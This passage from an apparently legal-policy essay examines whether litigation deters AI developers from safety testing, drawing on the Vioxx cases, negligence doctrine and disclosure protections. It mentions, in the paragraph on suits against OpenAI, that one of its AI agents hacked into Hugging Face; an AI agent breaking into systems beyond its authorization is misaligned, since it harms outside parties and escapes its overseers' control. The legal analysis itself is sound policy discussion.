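A developer that never runs the 1,000 simulated conversations has no bad result to hide. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits can therefore discourage companies from looking for dangers. A test may help a plaintiff prove the model can cause harm. It may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages as well as compensation. A company with such a result has reasons not to investigate further or tell anyone.

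Ramakrishnan acknowledges that ordinary commercial pressure creates much of this incentive, but lawsuits add to it. He thinks the problem may be worse for AI than for drugs or cars, because no comparable regulator makes AI developers test their products and disclose the risks. He also thinks strict liability would not solve it. A company that must pay for every injury its product causes has even more reason to avoid evidence that the product caused one, and a jury may still punish the company more severely if it knew of the danger.

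The suits against OpenAI give this argument some support. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident in July, when one of its AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Arkansas wants a pause on advanced model testing. The law should discourage tests that endanger outsiders, but a company watching these cases might conclude that it would be safer to run fewer tests and admit less.

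Testing can also help the defence. In *Raine*, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o before a Google announcement. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that GPT-4o "passed that testing, as shown by the safety scorecard" it publishes. Kierans and colleagues argue that good records reduce a careful company's liability, citing research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers took this view. That evidence comes from another industry, and it applies best to companies whose tests turn out well. A company that relies on its scorecard in court also gives the other side a reason to ask for the results behind it.

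Another reply is that ignorance is often no defence. Negligence law covers dangers a company should have known about, so a developer can be liable for failing to run a test that a careful company would have run. Van der Merwe and colleagues say, for example, that releasing a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse could lead to liability. But causation is hard to prove, because the claimant must show what the missing test would have found. A court could shift that burden to a developer that skipped an obvious test, but this would go further than the Vioxx courts did.

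Lawmakers could also protect companies that look for problems and report them. To encourage hospital staff to be frank, federal law already bars the use in lawsuits of many safety reports that hospitals share with specialist organizations. A similar rule for AI might prevent plaintiffs from using a promptly disclosed test result to claim punitive damages. It would have to exclude from protection any results that the company withheld or misrepresented. If it covered every internal safety discussion, it could hide evidence like Scolnick's emails, without which outsiders would know much less about what Merck believed.

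### How the argument fits Merck's conduct

Some of Merck's choices fit Ramakrishnan's theory. It never ran VALOR, the planned heart trial, and Scolnick thought it unwise to give the FDA the ADVANTAGE data. The trials Merck did run supplied most of the evidence against it. Without VIGOR and APPROVe, patients would have struggled to prove that Vioxx posed a risk or that Merck knew about it. *Garza* strengthened the incentive not to run trials by requiring two studies that matched the patient's use, since a company can choose not to conduct them.

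But the surviving records suggest that Merck feared lost sales more than lawsuits. Its planners predicted that a prominent heart warning would halve the sales of Vioxx, and its staff called doctors' concerns "obstacles". Merck would have worried about sales even if nobody could sue. Liability may still have mattered more than the records suggest, because courts normally keep legal advice confidential, so we can't tell how often Merck's lawyers advised against a study.

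The court outcomes also gave companies a reason to disclose risks. McDarby won because Merck had not adequately warned his doctor about a risk it knew of. Roche defeated 532 claims over the acne drug Accutane largely because the drug's label had described the danger. An AI developer that publishes a bad test result and acts on it should therefore be in a better legal position than one that finds the same result and plays it down. But it may still be worse off than a developer that never ran the test, unless a claimant can prove that the test should have been run.

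The Vioxx suits also uncovered evidence that regulators and journals had not found. A subpoena brought out the July 2000 memorandum about the three missing heart attacks, and researchers later used Merck's files to show how the company had counted deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. This evidence helped doctors understand what had gone wrong, but only after Vioxx had left the market.

Merck had to run some clinical trials, because the FDA would not have approved an untested drug. It ran the VIGOR trial to win a better label, and found the heart attacks while looking for a benefit to the stomach. But in the United States, an AI developer can generally release a model without passing any particular safety test. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits alone are not enough, and that the government or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate the risks properly.
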